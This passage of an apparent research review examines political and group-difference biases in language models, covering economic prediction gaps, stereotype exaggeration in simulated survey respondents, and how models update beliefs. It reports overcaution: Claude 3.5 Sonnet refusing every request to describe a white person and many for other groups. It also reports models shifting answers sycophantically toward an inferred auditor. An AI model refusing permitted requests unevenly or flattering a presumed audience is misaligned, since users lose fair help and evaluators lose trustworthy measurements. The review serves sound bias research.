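Seventeen of the 20 models did better on the pro-government items. The exceptions were Gemini 3 Flash and two Claude models, but a third Claude model, Haiku 4.5, had a gap of +12.8 points. Rewording the prompt made little difference. With five alternative prompts, run three times each on 16 of the models, the average gap stayed between 7.4 and 9.6 points for closed models and between 13.1 and 14.6 for open models.

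The gap was positive in all seven areas of economics that the researchers compared, but its size varied widely. It was 20.2 points in healthcare, 14.7 in welfare and redistribution, and 1.0 in trade. Only 38 items concerned trade, too few to measure a small gap precisely.

All the models did worse on contested pairs than on the rest. Closed models averaged 60.8% on contested pairs and 74.5% on the rest. Much of that difference comes from the 178 contested pairs that matched neither side. The published averages imply that closed models got about a fifth of these right, compared with 69% of the other 878 contested pairs.

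### Difficulty matching

Lee and colleagues tested whether the gap arose because pro-market items were harder. They had GPT-5 mini rate the difficulty of every item from 1 to 5. At each difficulty level within each area of economics, they then kept all the items of the less common kind and an equal number of the other kind, chosen at random. This left 352 items of each kind. The average gap across all 20 models fell only from 10.5 points to 9.5, and the same 17 models still did better on pro-government items.

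The weak point is the difficulty rating. GPT-5 mini, which rated the items, was also one of the models tested, with a gap of 9.7 points, and its prompt included the published sign. If pro-market results ran against its predictions, it may have rated them as harder, and matching on difficulty would then have removed part of a real bias. The five-point scale is also rough, so some of the remaining gap could come from differences in difficulty that it misses. Ratings based on how often economists answer each item correctly would be more convincing, but in the original benchmark three economists answered only ten questions per task, which is too few to produce such ratings.

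A preference for one sign could also produce a gap. In the original benchmark, models correctly identified 80% of the positive effects on economics questions but only 66% of the negative ones. If pro-government items had positive signs more often, models would do better on them for reasons unrelated to politics. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a regression on all 878 items that controlled for sign, model, subject and difficulty. Adding sign to the controls shrank the estimated advantage by about a tenth, but the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.5 times as high on pro-government items.

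### How base rates could produce the gap

The published signs match the pro-government view in 57.7% of cases and the opposing view in 42.3%. The models' predictions were split similarly, with 59.5% of those that matched either view matching the pro-government one.

A model can have a large accuracy gap between pro-government and pro-market items just by matching its guesses to how common each kind is. Suppose there are 60 pro-government items and 40 pro-market ones, and a model guesses at random, choosing the pro-government sign 60% of the time. On average, it gets 36 of the 60 pro-government items right (60%) and 16 of the 40 pro-market items right (40%), a gap of 20 points. But it makes 24 errors in each direction, so its directional error score is zero.

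With the real split, a model that guessed every answer in this way would have a gap of 15.4 points. Closed models averaged 68.3% across the two kinds of item. A model could reach that average by knowing 36.6% of the answers and guessing the rest, which would give it a gap of 0.634 × 15.4 = 9.8 points, compared with the actual 8.5. The same calculation for open models gives 12.6 points, compared with the actual 14.2. These estimates are somewhat too high because they ignore the answers "no effect" and "mixed". Even so, much of the gap could arise because models have learned which results economists usually publish.

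The directional error score is the better test of bias here, and it is small for closed models. The average closed model made about 270 errors, so a score of +2.3% means about six more errors towards the pro-government sign than towards the pro-market one, which chance could easily produce. For Qwen 3 8B, the difference was about 49 out of 290 errors, and a sign test gives a z of at least 2.9 if the errors are independent. Claude Opus 4.6 made about 27 more errors towards the pro-market sign, which chance could explain. The errors of some open models seem to lean further in one direction than base rates explain, but those of the average closed model do not.

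Matching items on difficulty does not rule out guessing from base rates. The matched set contains equal numbers of the two kinds of item, but a model that learned in training that the pro-government sign is more common would still guess it more often, which would raise its error score above zero. This may be why 18 of the 20 models had positive error scores after matching, up from 15 before.

Lee and colleagues compared two tuned Qwen models with their base versions, and the results are better evidence that tuning added a lean than that pretraining did. The base versions' directional error scores were close to zero, at −2.0% and +1.9%, as they would be if the models were guessing from base rates. After tuning, the scores were +9.6% and +16.9%. The researchers suggest that part of the lean originates in pretraining, because the base versions already had accuracy gaps of 11.5 and 9.9 points,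 but guessing from base rates could also produce such gaps.

Putting one solved example in the prompt did not reliably correct the lean. On pro-market items, models gave the pro-market sign 4.6 percentage points less often when given an example with a pro-market result, but the comparison is rough because the two conditions used different items.

### Labels written by language models

Language models also labelled which sign each political side would expect, which could make the test circular. If the labelling models tended to give the pro-government side whichever sign they rated more plausible, models with similar training would favour the same signs and do better on pro-government items because of how those items were labelled.

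The labelling models did not see the published sign, but their prompt included the paper's title, which can hint at the result. Two economics professors reviewed 126 of the classifications; one accepted 93.6% of them and the other 98.4%, which suggests that gross errors are rare. However, the professors saw each classification before judging it, and the models had classed about a third of the sampled pairs as neutral. A stronger check would be to ask economists of different political views to write the expected signs themselves, without seeing the models' labels.

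### Published results as the answer key

The published signs are also less secure than established findings. Each is a single paper's preferred estimate, and only about half of the social science claims in the SCORE programme replicated. Leading journals may prefer significant or surprising results, and economists may choose to study policies they expect to work. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such selection could skew the signs, and cite their sign control result as relevant. But that control separates increases from decreases, so it would not detect a preference for results that favour one political side.

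Researchers disagree about whether economists' politics affect their results. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, examined an experiment in which 71 teams used the same data to estimate whether immigration affects public support for social programmes. They reported that the teams' findings correlated with their members' views on immigration policy. Auspurg and Brüderl, in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the numbers but traced the correlation to a coding error that effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams that contradicted it. This leaves no firm evidence that the published findings used to score the 20 models are politically biased, but the tests of those models cannot rule it out. Repeating the tests on effects that several independent studies have confirmed would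 reduce this uncertainty.

### Whether the models remembered the papers

A model that has read a paper can recall its result instead of predicting it. For the original benchmark, Lee and colleagues gave models 68 questions without the papers' titles or authors and asked them to identify the sources. On average, closed models gave the correct title, journal and at least one author 22.7% of the time, and open models did so 0.6% of the time. Models that recognised a paper were not reliably more accurate on its question. In a related task with papers issued after August 2025, average accuracy was 4.7 points lower for closed models and 1.0 point higher for open ones. The 2025 study *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* similarly found that GPT-4o was no less accurate on experiments published after its training data ended.

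Memory is unlikely to have produced the gap, because the gap was widest in the open models that almost never recognised a paper. Memory might have hidden a gap in some closed models. Of the seventeen models that took both the recall test and the political test, the three that did slightly better on pro-market items also had the highest recall rates: 58.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, 26.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 22.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They may have relied less on expectations because they remembered more results, although they are also strong models in other ways.

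A model that fails to name a paper may still remember its finding. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a more direct test of whether a model's forecasts are more accurate on items whose direction it is more likely to recall. Another approach would be to apply the political labels to new studies, such as those Vivalt used. That would also bring in newer models, which matters because the gap was smaller in the most recent of the 20 models.

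### Truthfulness training and political statements

In an earlier experiment, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found a left-leaning preference in reward models trained on facts with almost no political content (*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*). Reward models score possible replies, and developers use them to tune other models. The researchers first tested three publicly available reward models, trained on human preferences, with 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher average scores.

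Human raters' politics could explain that result, so the researchers trained new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used base models of three sizes and four datasets: common misconceptions, facts from Wikipedia, school science, and simple facts written by language models. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the trained model scored left-leaning statements higher on average than right-leaning ones, and larger models usually leaned further left.

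Fulay and colleagues considered two explanations for the lean. The first was political content in the datasets. About 2% of the misconceptions dataset and less than 1% of the others concerned politics, but the lean appeared even after they removed the political examples they found. The second was style, since false statements and right-leaning ones might both contain more negations, for example. To test this, they trained a simple model that used only short word sequences. It showed a similar lean only on the facts written by language models, so style does not explain most of the effect.

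These results concern preferences between statements that mix facts with values, so they should not be read as factual errors. The pattern across topics also differs from that in the economic study. The reward models leaned left most strongly on topics such as climate, energy and labour unions, but preferred right-leaning statements on taxation. In the economic study, models did better on pro-government items in taxation as well. If one general political bias explained both results, the two studies should agree more closely on which topics lean left and which lean right.

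### Later studies of political lean

Nobody appears to have repeated the truthfulness experiment directly. A replication should include a control that the original lacked, a reward model trained on equally apolitical data unrelated to truth. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning itself can change a model's score on a political questionnaire, so part of the shift might not be due to truthfulness.

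Other researchers have confirmed that tuned models tend to express left-leaning views. *IssueBench* (2025), which measures the stance of models' writing on political issues, found that every model tested was closer to Democratic than to Republican voters across 20 issues. There is less agreement about the effect of model size. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models aligned more closely with left-leaning German parties, whereas *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that size had little effect among open tuned models. The economic study does not resolve this disagreement, because the accuracy gap shrank with size among the Qwen models but was largest in the biggest Llama model.

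Part of the measured lean may depend on who the model infers is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), all six models leaned left on three questionnaires by default. When the prompt presented the person asking as a conservative Republican, the models' answers moved right, and these shifts were eight times as large as leftward ones. The paper concludes that the models had been accommodating an assumed audience. Lee and colleagues told models to act as expert economists and did not describe the person asking, so an assumed audience could have affected their results too.

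### Explanations for the left-leaning scores

One possible explanation is that the lean comes from the training data. Fulay told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that the same lean appeared whichever dataset the team used. According to the magazine, this could mean that no dataset is completely objective, or that the models already associated truth with one political side before the team trained them. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found 1.66 to 6.29 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones in the training datasets it examined. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated at 0.88 with those of the models. Eight is a small sample, but the result fits the idea that models learn political associations in pretraining and that later training on unrelated facts can bring them out.

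Fine-tuning a model on text with a political lean can affect even its choices between literal directions. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) fine-tuned models on apparently harmless text that leaned left or right, then had them choose between pairs of directions. The original model chose "starboard" over "port" 47% of the time. Models trained on right-leaning text did so 58% to 62% of the time, and those trained on left-leaning text 35% to 47%. Choices between "east" and "west", which aren't associated with the political left or right in the same way, hardly changed.

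Another possibility is that the facts favour one side. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that an honest model will accept the scientific consensus on climate change and vaccines, which people on the far right reject more often. This may explain answers about those subjects, but it is less convincing for reward models trained on apolitical facts, or for their preference on taxation. It also doesn't explain the economic results well. If published findings favoured the pro-government side, an accurate model would give more pro-government answers, but it would be equally accurate when the findings favoured the market. A gap in accuracy would appear only if the model guessed some answers from the general pattern.

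Hagendorff also argues that developers' goals favour the left. Developers train models to avoid harm and treat people fairly, values he associates with progressives, but do not train them to respect authority, loyalty or tradition. *Only a Little to the Left* supports this argument, as it found that base models were close to neutral and that tuning moved them left. But Fulay and colleagues trained their reward models from base models using only true and false statements, so these goals cannot explain their result. "Inevitable" is also too strong a word if the lean comes from developers' choices about which values to include.

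### The missing neutral point

There may be no agreed neutral position, although all these explanations treat the lean as a departure from one. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, argue that political bias is not well defined because political neutrality isn't. They compared 43 models with US legislators, judges and voters. Many models looked moderate overall only because strongly liberal positions on some issues offset strongly conservative positions on others.

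*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) adds that refusing to take a position can favour one side. Philosophers have made similar points about governments. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), John Rawls distinguished neutral procedures, neutral aims and neutral effects, and thought that no institution could achieve all three. Joseph Raz argued that neutrality can be a matter of degree, so one system may be more neutral than another.

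Even when a model's predictions can be checked against published results, there are two reasonable definitions of an unbiased model. One requires equal accuracy on pro-government and pro-market items, and the other requires equal numbers of errors in each direction. When 57.7% of the published signs are pro-government and 42.3% are pro-market, a model that makes mistakes cannot generally satisfy both. If it gets 30% of each kind wrong, always by giving the other side's sign, it makes more errors towards the market because there are more pro-government items, and its directional error score is −15.5%. The two definitions conflict for Grok 4.1 Fast, which leans slightly towards the government by its accuracy gap and towards the market by its errors.

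For questions without an answer key, a tester can compare how a model treats matching requests from the two political sides. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) rewards models for responding to paired political prompts with similar tone and helpfulness. Both rewards are necessary because a model trained only for similar tone learns to hedge or refuse, while one trained only for similar helpfulness learns to argue uncritically for whatever the user requests. Symmetry is a suitable standard for requests for arguments or opinions, but not for questions such as whether a particular subsidy raised employment, where the evidence may support only one side.

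## Do models exaggerate or understate measured differences between groups?

The tests of economic predictions scored only the direction of an effect. Statistics on groups also give the size of a difference, so a model can correctly identify which group is higher and still exaggerate or understate the gap. It can also decline to answer. Exaggerating a gap reinforces stereotypes, and understating it can hide a real disadvantage, such as higher unemployment.

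A simple ratio measures the error:

R = difference according to the model ÷ measured difference

Suppose 60% of one group and 50% of another own their homes. A model that answers 65% and 45% has a ratio of 2, because its 20-point gap is twice the measured one. A model that answers 56% and 54% has a ratio of 0.2, and one that swaps the two measured figures has a ratio of −1. A model that answers 30% and 20% has a ratio of 1 even though both shares are wrong, so testers should also check the shares themselves. The ratio is unreliable when the measured difference is close to zero. If the measured gap is half a point, a model that estimates 2.5 points has a ratio of 5, although it is off by only 2 points.

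### Representativeness and party stereotypes

People often judge a group by traits that set it apart, even if most of its members lack them. Psychologists call such traits representative, and measure this with a likelihood ratio:

representativeness of trait a for group G = P(a | G) ÷ P(a | comparison group)

*Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of red hair. About 10% of people of Irish descent have it, compared with less than 2% of people worldwide. Because red hair is more than five times as common among the Irish, it comes to mind easily when people think of them, and people overestimate how many Irish people have it.

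To measure the exaggeration, Jeoung and colleagues use the equation

believed average of G = (1 + γ) × true average of G − γ × true average of the other group.

If γ is zero, the belief is accurate. A positive γ pushes the believed average away from the other group's. If the same γ applies to both groups, subtracting one equation from the other shows that the believed gap is 1 + 2γ times the true one. The equation assumes that a stereotype starts from a real difference, which isn't always true. *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality* (2023) cites evidence that stereotypes about gender and personality are fairly accurate but those about national character mostly are not.

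The researchers took ten questions from a long-running survey of American voters, such as whether government or private insurance should pay for health care. Most used a scale from 1 to 7. Republicans and Democrats had given their own positions, and both people and models estimated where each party stood. The average γ was 0.44 for people and between 0.59 and 1.66 for the six models. If Republicans averaged 4.5 on a question and Democrats 3, the estimate for Republicans would be 5.2 with a γ of 0.44 and 7.0, the top of the scale, with a γ of 1.66.

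The order of the models means little, because there were only ten questions and γ varied widely between them. The voters also described themselves, while the estimates concerned "the Republican Party" and "the Democratic Party". A party's programme may be more extreme than its average supporter's views, so part of γ may not be an error. People's estimates are a fairer comparison, because people answered the same question as the models.

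A warning about this habit of thought reduced the exaggeration. GPT-4's score on a separate index fell from 115 to 27, compared with 18 for the voters' own answers. The warning may have elicited a more accurate estimate that the model could already produce, or it may simply have prompted more moderate numbers.

### Three tasks

Studies of group differences give models three different tasks.

| Task | Example | Standard for a good answer |
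|---|---|---|
| Stating a statistic | Which group has the higher unemployment rate? | The official figure |
| Simulating a person | Answer this survey as a conservative man of 60 would | Over many simulated people, the averages and the variety of the real group |
| Judging an individual | Which of these four shoppers stole something? | Evidence about that person |

*FACT-OR-FAIR* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared the first task with the third, after users found that Google's Gemini had drawn black Vikings and Asian Nazis. It used 19 US statistics on the economy, society and health from bodies such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the FBI. Each objective question defined a statistic and asked which sex, or which of four racial groups, had the highest or lowest value. Each subjective question described a situation and gave the name, age, gender and race of some invented people.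 In one, a supermarket guard must decide which of four people is least likely to have shoplifted. The profiles contain no evidence about the theft, so the researchers treat a random choice as ideal.

The factuality score is the share of answers that match the statistic. The fairness score combines two quantities. One is entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its choices over k groups:

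E = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₖ ln pₖ) ÷ ln k,

where p₁ to pₖ are the shares of its choices that go to each group. It is 1 if the model chooses all groups equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The other compares the model's choices for "highest" (p) with its choices for "lowest" (q):

K = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ)).

A model that always chose men would have an entropy of 0 but a K of 1, because it would link men with high and low values alike. The fairness score is E + K − E × K, which is never lower than the larger of E and K, so it can be high even when one of them is low.

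The six language models, all released by 2024, correctly answered 84% to 97% of the objective questions about gender but only 40% to 55% of those about race, where guessing would give 25%. Some of the errors may be in the answer key, since organisations define racial groups differently and the questions gave no year. The questions also test only the order of the groups, so a model that greatly exaggerated the difference between two groups would still get full marks if the order was right.

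The same models' fairness scores averaged above 0.96 on the subjective questions. In the basic scenarios, their choices matched the statistics 52% to 54% of the time for gender and 26% to 33% of the time for race, which is close to chance.

### The trade-off between factuality and fairness

Huang and colleagues prove that high factuality limits entropy. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with probability a. The k − 1 wrong answers share the remaining 1 − a. To find the greatest possible entropy, the researchers set its derivative with respect to each wrong answer's probability to zero while holding the total fixed. This gives the same condition for every wrong answer, so each must have the probability (1 − a) ÷ (k − 1). Therefore

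E ≤ −[a ln a + (1 − a) ln((1 − a) ÷ (k − 1))] ÷ ln k.

With four groups, a model that is right 70% of the time can have an entropy of at most 0.68, and one that is always right has an entropy of zero.

The proof is sound, but it only covers answers to the same question. A model's answer shouldn't vary when it is asked which group has the highest unemployment rate, and the same model can still choose evenly among four job applicants. The tested models, for example, answered questions about gender statistics well and chose almost evenly between individual men and women.

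### Simulated survey respondents

Companies and researchers increasingly have models answer surveys in place of people. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested this with ten questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries in their data. They gave four models the profiles of real respondents, including age, sex and education, and asked how each person would answer. They then calculated how much of the variation in answers each characteristic explained:

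η² = variation between groups ÷ (variation between groups + variation within groups).

Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, political views explained 1.5% of the variation among real people and up to about 67% in the models' answers. Politics made little difference to real respondents' confidence in banks, as between 13% and 24% of them in each of seven political categories had "a great deal" of confidence.

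η² can rise when answers within each group become more alike, even if the gap between the groups stays the same. Suppose liberals and conservatives are equally numerous and their average answers differ by 0.6 points. The variance between the groups is 0.3² = 0.09. If answers within each group have a standard deviation of 0.9, η² is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.81) = 10%. If that standard deviation shrinks to 0.25 and the gap stays at 0.6 points, η² rises to 59%. Simulated conservatives may therefore be too similar to one another even if they are not too far from simulated liberals on average.

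Chen and colleagues also directly measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest shares on each question. The median ratio of model gap to human gap ranged from 1.3 to 4.7, depending on the model and survey. In one case, real people with different levels of education differed by under 5 points on whether government should provide for everyone, while simulated people differed by 74.

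Part of this inflation could come from asking models for a single answer per person. If 55% of one group and 45% of another agree with a statement, a model that gives each person's most likely answer will have everyone in the first group agree and nobody in the second. This turns a 10-point difference into a 100-point one, a ratio of 10, even though the model's probabilities may match both percentages. But the excess in η² persisted when the researchers asked for the probability of each answer instead.

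Sample size is another problem, because the human figures came from the full surveys but the models simulated only about 100 people per question. With 100 people in seven groups, chance alone makes group membership explain about 6% of the variation. The median excess in η² was between about 3 and 14 percentage points in all but one unreliable case, so chance could account for a good part of it, though it cannot explain a figure like 67%.

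*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) gives better evidence that models exaggerate the gaps. It drew each simulated answer at random from the model's probabilities, and the gaps between Democrats and Republicans were still 1.39 to 2.23 times as large as the real ones. Two separate samples of real people gave ratios between 0.98 and 1.09. The recent GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme model, but it also answered all of a simulated person's questions at once, which may have made its answers more uniform.

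### Simulations that shrink the gap

Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, found the opposite error, with models making groups look more alike than they really were. They gave models each real respondent's profile and eight of that person's earlier answers, then looked only at pairs of groups with a real difference of at least 5 percentage points that was unlikely to be due to chance. The models preserved differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but shrank or reversed differences in attitudes to government and inequality. The errors were worst for religious affiliation and ethnic origin, and they persisted in larger models.

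The choice of pairs partly explains the conflict. Chen and colleagues included pairs of groups that barely differ, where any invented gap produces a high ratio, while Wang, Shan and Ku excluded such pairs. Requiring a large measured difference also selects some pairs whose difference is large partly by chance, which lowers the ratio a little. The earlier answers probably matter too, because they give the model information besides the label.

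Even so, group labels strongly affected the models' answers. When the researchers gave each respondent a randomly chosen person's profile, the answers differed more between the groups named in the prompts than between the respondents' actual groups. A model can therefore rely too heavily on group labels and still understate the differences between groups.

One model can also err in both directions. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026), GPT-4o mini exaggerated political polarisation when the prompt contained a full description of a person. As the researchers removed party membership, voting behaviour and other details, the polarisation in the model's answers fell below the real level.

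### Invented people compared with polls

In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) had four models invent people rather than simulate known respondents. They asked for a 200-word description of someone from a given group, or with a given name, followed by the person's politics, religion and other attributes. They distinguish stereotype bias, where a model gives different groups different attributes, from deviation bias, where its results differ from census and polling data.

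GPT-4o mini made 99.8% of people with men's names and 100% of those with women's names liberal. The difference between the sexes was almost zero, but both figures were far from the polls. When the prompt specified a man or a woman, Command R+ made 70% of men and 18% of women conservative. The effect sizes in the paper imply poll shares of about 28% and 25%, so the model widened the gap from about 3 points to 52.

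The results for names are harder to interpret. GPT-4o mini made 80% of people with typically white names Jewish, but when people were described as white, it made all of them Christian. The researchers picked the most ethnically distinctive baby names in New York City, which has a large Jewish population, and compared the results with national data. The model may therefore have recognised Jewish names correctly.

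Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every request to describe a white person, about half of the requests for black and Asian people, and only 4% of those for Hispanic people. No ratio can express this pattern, and averaging the remaining answers would hide it.

### Exaggerating a difference and inventing one

Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, used four inkblots and eight abstract artworks, on which groups should have no established views. They asked 300 people what each picture brought to mind. Other people predicted the responses of two opposing groups, such as Republicans and Democrats or introverts and extroverts. Two models did both tasks, taking on a group identity when they said what the pictures brought to mind. A model then tried to identify the group from the words alone, where guessing would be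 right 50% of the time.

The table gives its accuracy for Republicans and Democrats, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

| Source of the words | Own associations | Predicted associations |
|---|---|---|
| People | 49.3% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.5% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 64.0% | 79.3% |

People's predictions stayed fairly close in meaning to the real responses, but the models' predictions formed separate clusters unrelated to them. Zhao and colleagues therefore say that people exaggerate stereotypes while models "hallucinate" them.

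That contrast is too sharp, because people must also have invented some of the difference they predicted. The judge could not tell real Republicans' words from real Democrats', so there was little or no difference to exaggerate. The instructions encouraged this by falsely stating that research had found differences. The judge may also have missed real differences that did not match its stereotypes. But the models clearly went further than people did. With Llama as the judge, GPT-4o mini's predictions were still identifiable 83.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for people's.

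### Why a bias may appear in only one task

A model could report a gap between groups correctly, inflate it when simulating a population, and ignore it when choosing between two people. Stating a statistic requires recalling a figure, while simulating a population also requires varying the answers. A model that correctly reports that 20% of conservatives trust banks can still give every simulated conservative the same answer. When a model judges individuals, tuning may discourage it from using group membership at all.

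None of these studies tested the same models on the same statistic in all three forms. A tester could ask a model what share of conservatives have great confidence in banks, have it simulate a thousand conservatives, and compare both results with the survey. If only the simulation was wrong, the error would come from how the model produces individual answers.

### Reporting a statistic and applying it

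Suppose 2% of one group and 1% of another shoplift. The first group's rate is twice as high, but a guard who accused its members on that basis would be wrong 98% of the time. Evidence about the person is usually much stronger. Group membership doubles the odds here, while clear camera footage might multiply them by a thousand. There is also a moral objection that people should not be suspected because of what others in their group have done. And some statistics partly reflect how groups were treated earlier, as when police record more crime where they patrol more.

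These arguments are weaker when the information helps the person concerned. A doctor who ignored the effect of age on risk would treat some patients worse. Huang and colleagues apply their standard of random choice to both theft and health risks, but it is harder to defend for health risks.

None of this justifies misreporting the figure. Officials cannot address unequal death rates or unemployment that they do not know about, and an accurate number can correct an exaggerated belief. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that 90% of Fortune 500 executives were men in 2024, but 60% of US pharmacists are now women. A model would therefore be less accurate about executives if it avoided the male stereotype, and about pharmacists if it followed it.

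Reporting a statistic can still influence a later judgment. Huang and colleagues stated at the start of a scenario which groups had the highest and lowest values, then asked models who was most likely to fit. The models chose a member of the racial group with the highest value 44% to 53% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They may have treated the statement as a hint to use the statistic, but a user who asks for a crime rate and then for a judgment about a suspect in the same conversation gives the model much the same hint.

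## How do models weigh new evidence against what they already hold?

When new evidence conflicts with an established finding, a language model can keep an expectation that the data contradict, or give up the finding on weak evidence. The 2010 muonic-hydrogen measurement of the proton's radius contradicted the tabulated value, and anyone who dismissed it for that reason would have stayed wrong for years. But many surprising results fail to replicate, so someone who abandoned a tabulated value whenever a new paper disagreed with it would also often be wrong.

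### A conflict hidden in laboratory reports

Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026), in *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, tested for the first mistake with a puzzle about twelve laboratories that repeat some of one another's experiments. A copying accident may have flipped every sign in some laboratories' records, so that increases appear as decreases. The model has to work out which laboratories' records are flipped.

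If two laboratories report the same direction for a shared experiment, either both records are flipped or neither is, and if they report opposite directions, exactly one is. If laboratory A agrees with B and B agrees with C, then A and C should also agree. If they don't, no choice of which records are flipped fits all three comparisons, and the best choice fits as many as possible.

Each full puzzle had 24 constraints. The best answer satisfied 23, the second-best satisfied 22, and no other satisfied more than 21. The researchers turned the shared experiments into 44 reports in scientific prose, without identifying which reports described the same experiment. In one version, the second-best answer fitted the expected biology much better than the best one. For a neutral version, they reversed both reports of selected experiments, which removed the biological preference but preserved every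 agreement and disagreement.

The table gives the share of 48 puzzles in which each model chose the best-supported answer or the biologically expected one.

| Model | Bare constraints: best answer | Prose favouring expected biology: best answer | Same prose: expected answer | Neutral prose: best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 65% | 31% | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73% | 27% | 71% | 60% |
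| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 13% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 27% | 71% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 31% | 33% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92% | 0% | 88% | 69% |

Claude Opus 5 could solve the logical problem, but it usually chose the expected answer when the prose favoured one. It chose that answer only 2% of the time in the neutral version. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers changed so little between versions that the difference could be due to chance. The framing affected the Claude models more on average, but GPT-5.6 Terra chose the expected answer as often as Claude Opus 5 did.

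Part of the difficulty was recognising which reports to compare. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 5 to put the biology-favoured reports into a formal representation, it found the best answer in 44% of cases. Adding one sentence explaining that two laboratories had performed each experiment raised this to 92%. But the model had solved 79% of the neutral puzzles without either hint, so it could usually find the pairs by itself. It may often have stopped at a plausible answer that required no pairing, but the researchers recorded only final answers and could not check this.

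It is debatable whether the expected answer was a mistake. It agreed with expected biology on 15 to 21 more of the 44 reports, and Zeevi and colleagues do not claim that following the constraints is more scientifically correct. However, the prompt allowed for only one inconsistent comparison, and the expected answer requires two. The expected directions also came from a language model, not from measurements, so the experiment shows that models defer to plausible biology rather than to established findings.

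### The martingale test

A second test needs no answer key. It relies on the martingale property introduced earlier, which means that a rational reasoner's starting view can't be used to predict how that view will change.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measure violations by fitting a straight line across many questions:

change in credence = M × starting credence + constant + error.

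For a rational reasoner, M should be close to zero. Suppose a model starts with credences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on three questions and ends with 0.17, 0.50 and 0.83. The changes are −0.03, 0 and +0.03. From the first question to the last, the change rises by 0.06 and the starting credence by 0.6, so M is 0.06/0.6 = 0.1. A positive M means the model tends to become more confident in its initial view.

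He and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on forecasting questions, contested opinions and whether a conference should accept a paper. They used GPT-4o to estimate the credence expressed at each step of the models' reasoning. When models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for opinions. These values are for a single step, so the effect can build up. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions instead, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

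Random errors in reading the starting credence cannot explain the positive scores. If GPT-4o overestimates a starting credence, the next reading will tend to be lower, which reduces M. Excessive caution at the start could explain them. If a model starts at 0.7 when the facts justify 0.9, sound reasoning will move it further in the direction it already leaned. In that case, forecasts should be better when M is higher, but He and colleagues found that they were worse when scores were further from zero. They found no such link for the conference papers, and the opinion questions have no correct answers to check against. The evidence that models harmfully entrench their views is therefore strongest for forecasting, where the effect was smallest.

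The three negative values of M all came from the paper decisions, under a prompt that told models to hold on to their initial views. That instruction should have raised M, so the result casts some doubt on the score. Telling models to think critically hardly changed the overall average, which was 0.072 compared with 0.075 without any instruction.

### Testing a guess

A reasoner can also hold on to a wrong idea by looking only for evidence that fits it. In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. Someone who guessed "numbers rising by two" might try 8-10-12 and be told that it fits. But the rule was any three rising numbers, and only a triple that breaks the guess, such as 1-5-20, can show that the guess is too narrow.

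In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 80 such games with various hidden rules on 11 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. In each of 45 rounds, the models guessed a rule and tested a triple. They proposed between 0.14 and 0.72 tests that contradicted their current guess for every test that fitted it, so all 11 mostly looked for confirmation. They discovered between 6% and 73% of the rules, and models that tried more tests contradicting their guesses tended to discover more.

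Prompts that asked for opposites or for a pair of complementary rules raised the average success rate of the six reasoning models from 42% to 56%. They also made most of these models reason longer, which may account for some of the gain. Without reasoning, asking for opposites raised average success from 19% to 25%, but asking for complementary rules lowered it to 13%. Reasoning did not reduce the preference for confirmation. It raised the share of games that Qwen3-32B solved from 33% to 41%, but lowered the model's ratio of contradictory to confirming tests from 0.50 to 0.14.

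Choosing a test that fits the current guess isn't always a sign of bias. If the guess is "three even numbers" and the rule is "three rising even numbers", 8-6-4 fits the guess but breaks the rule, so testing it shows that the guess is wrong. Jhaveri and colleagues mostly used broad rules, for which confirming tests are less useful, but their ratio would be a poor measure of bias for narrower rules.

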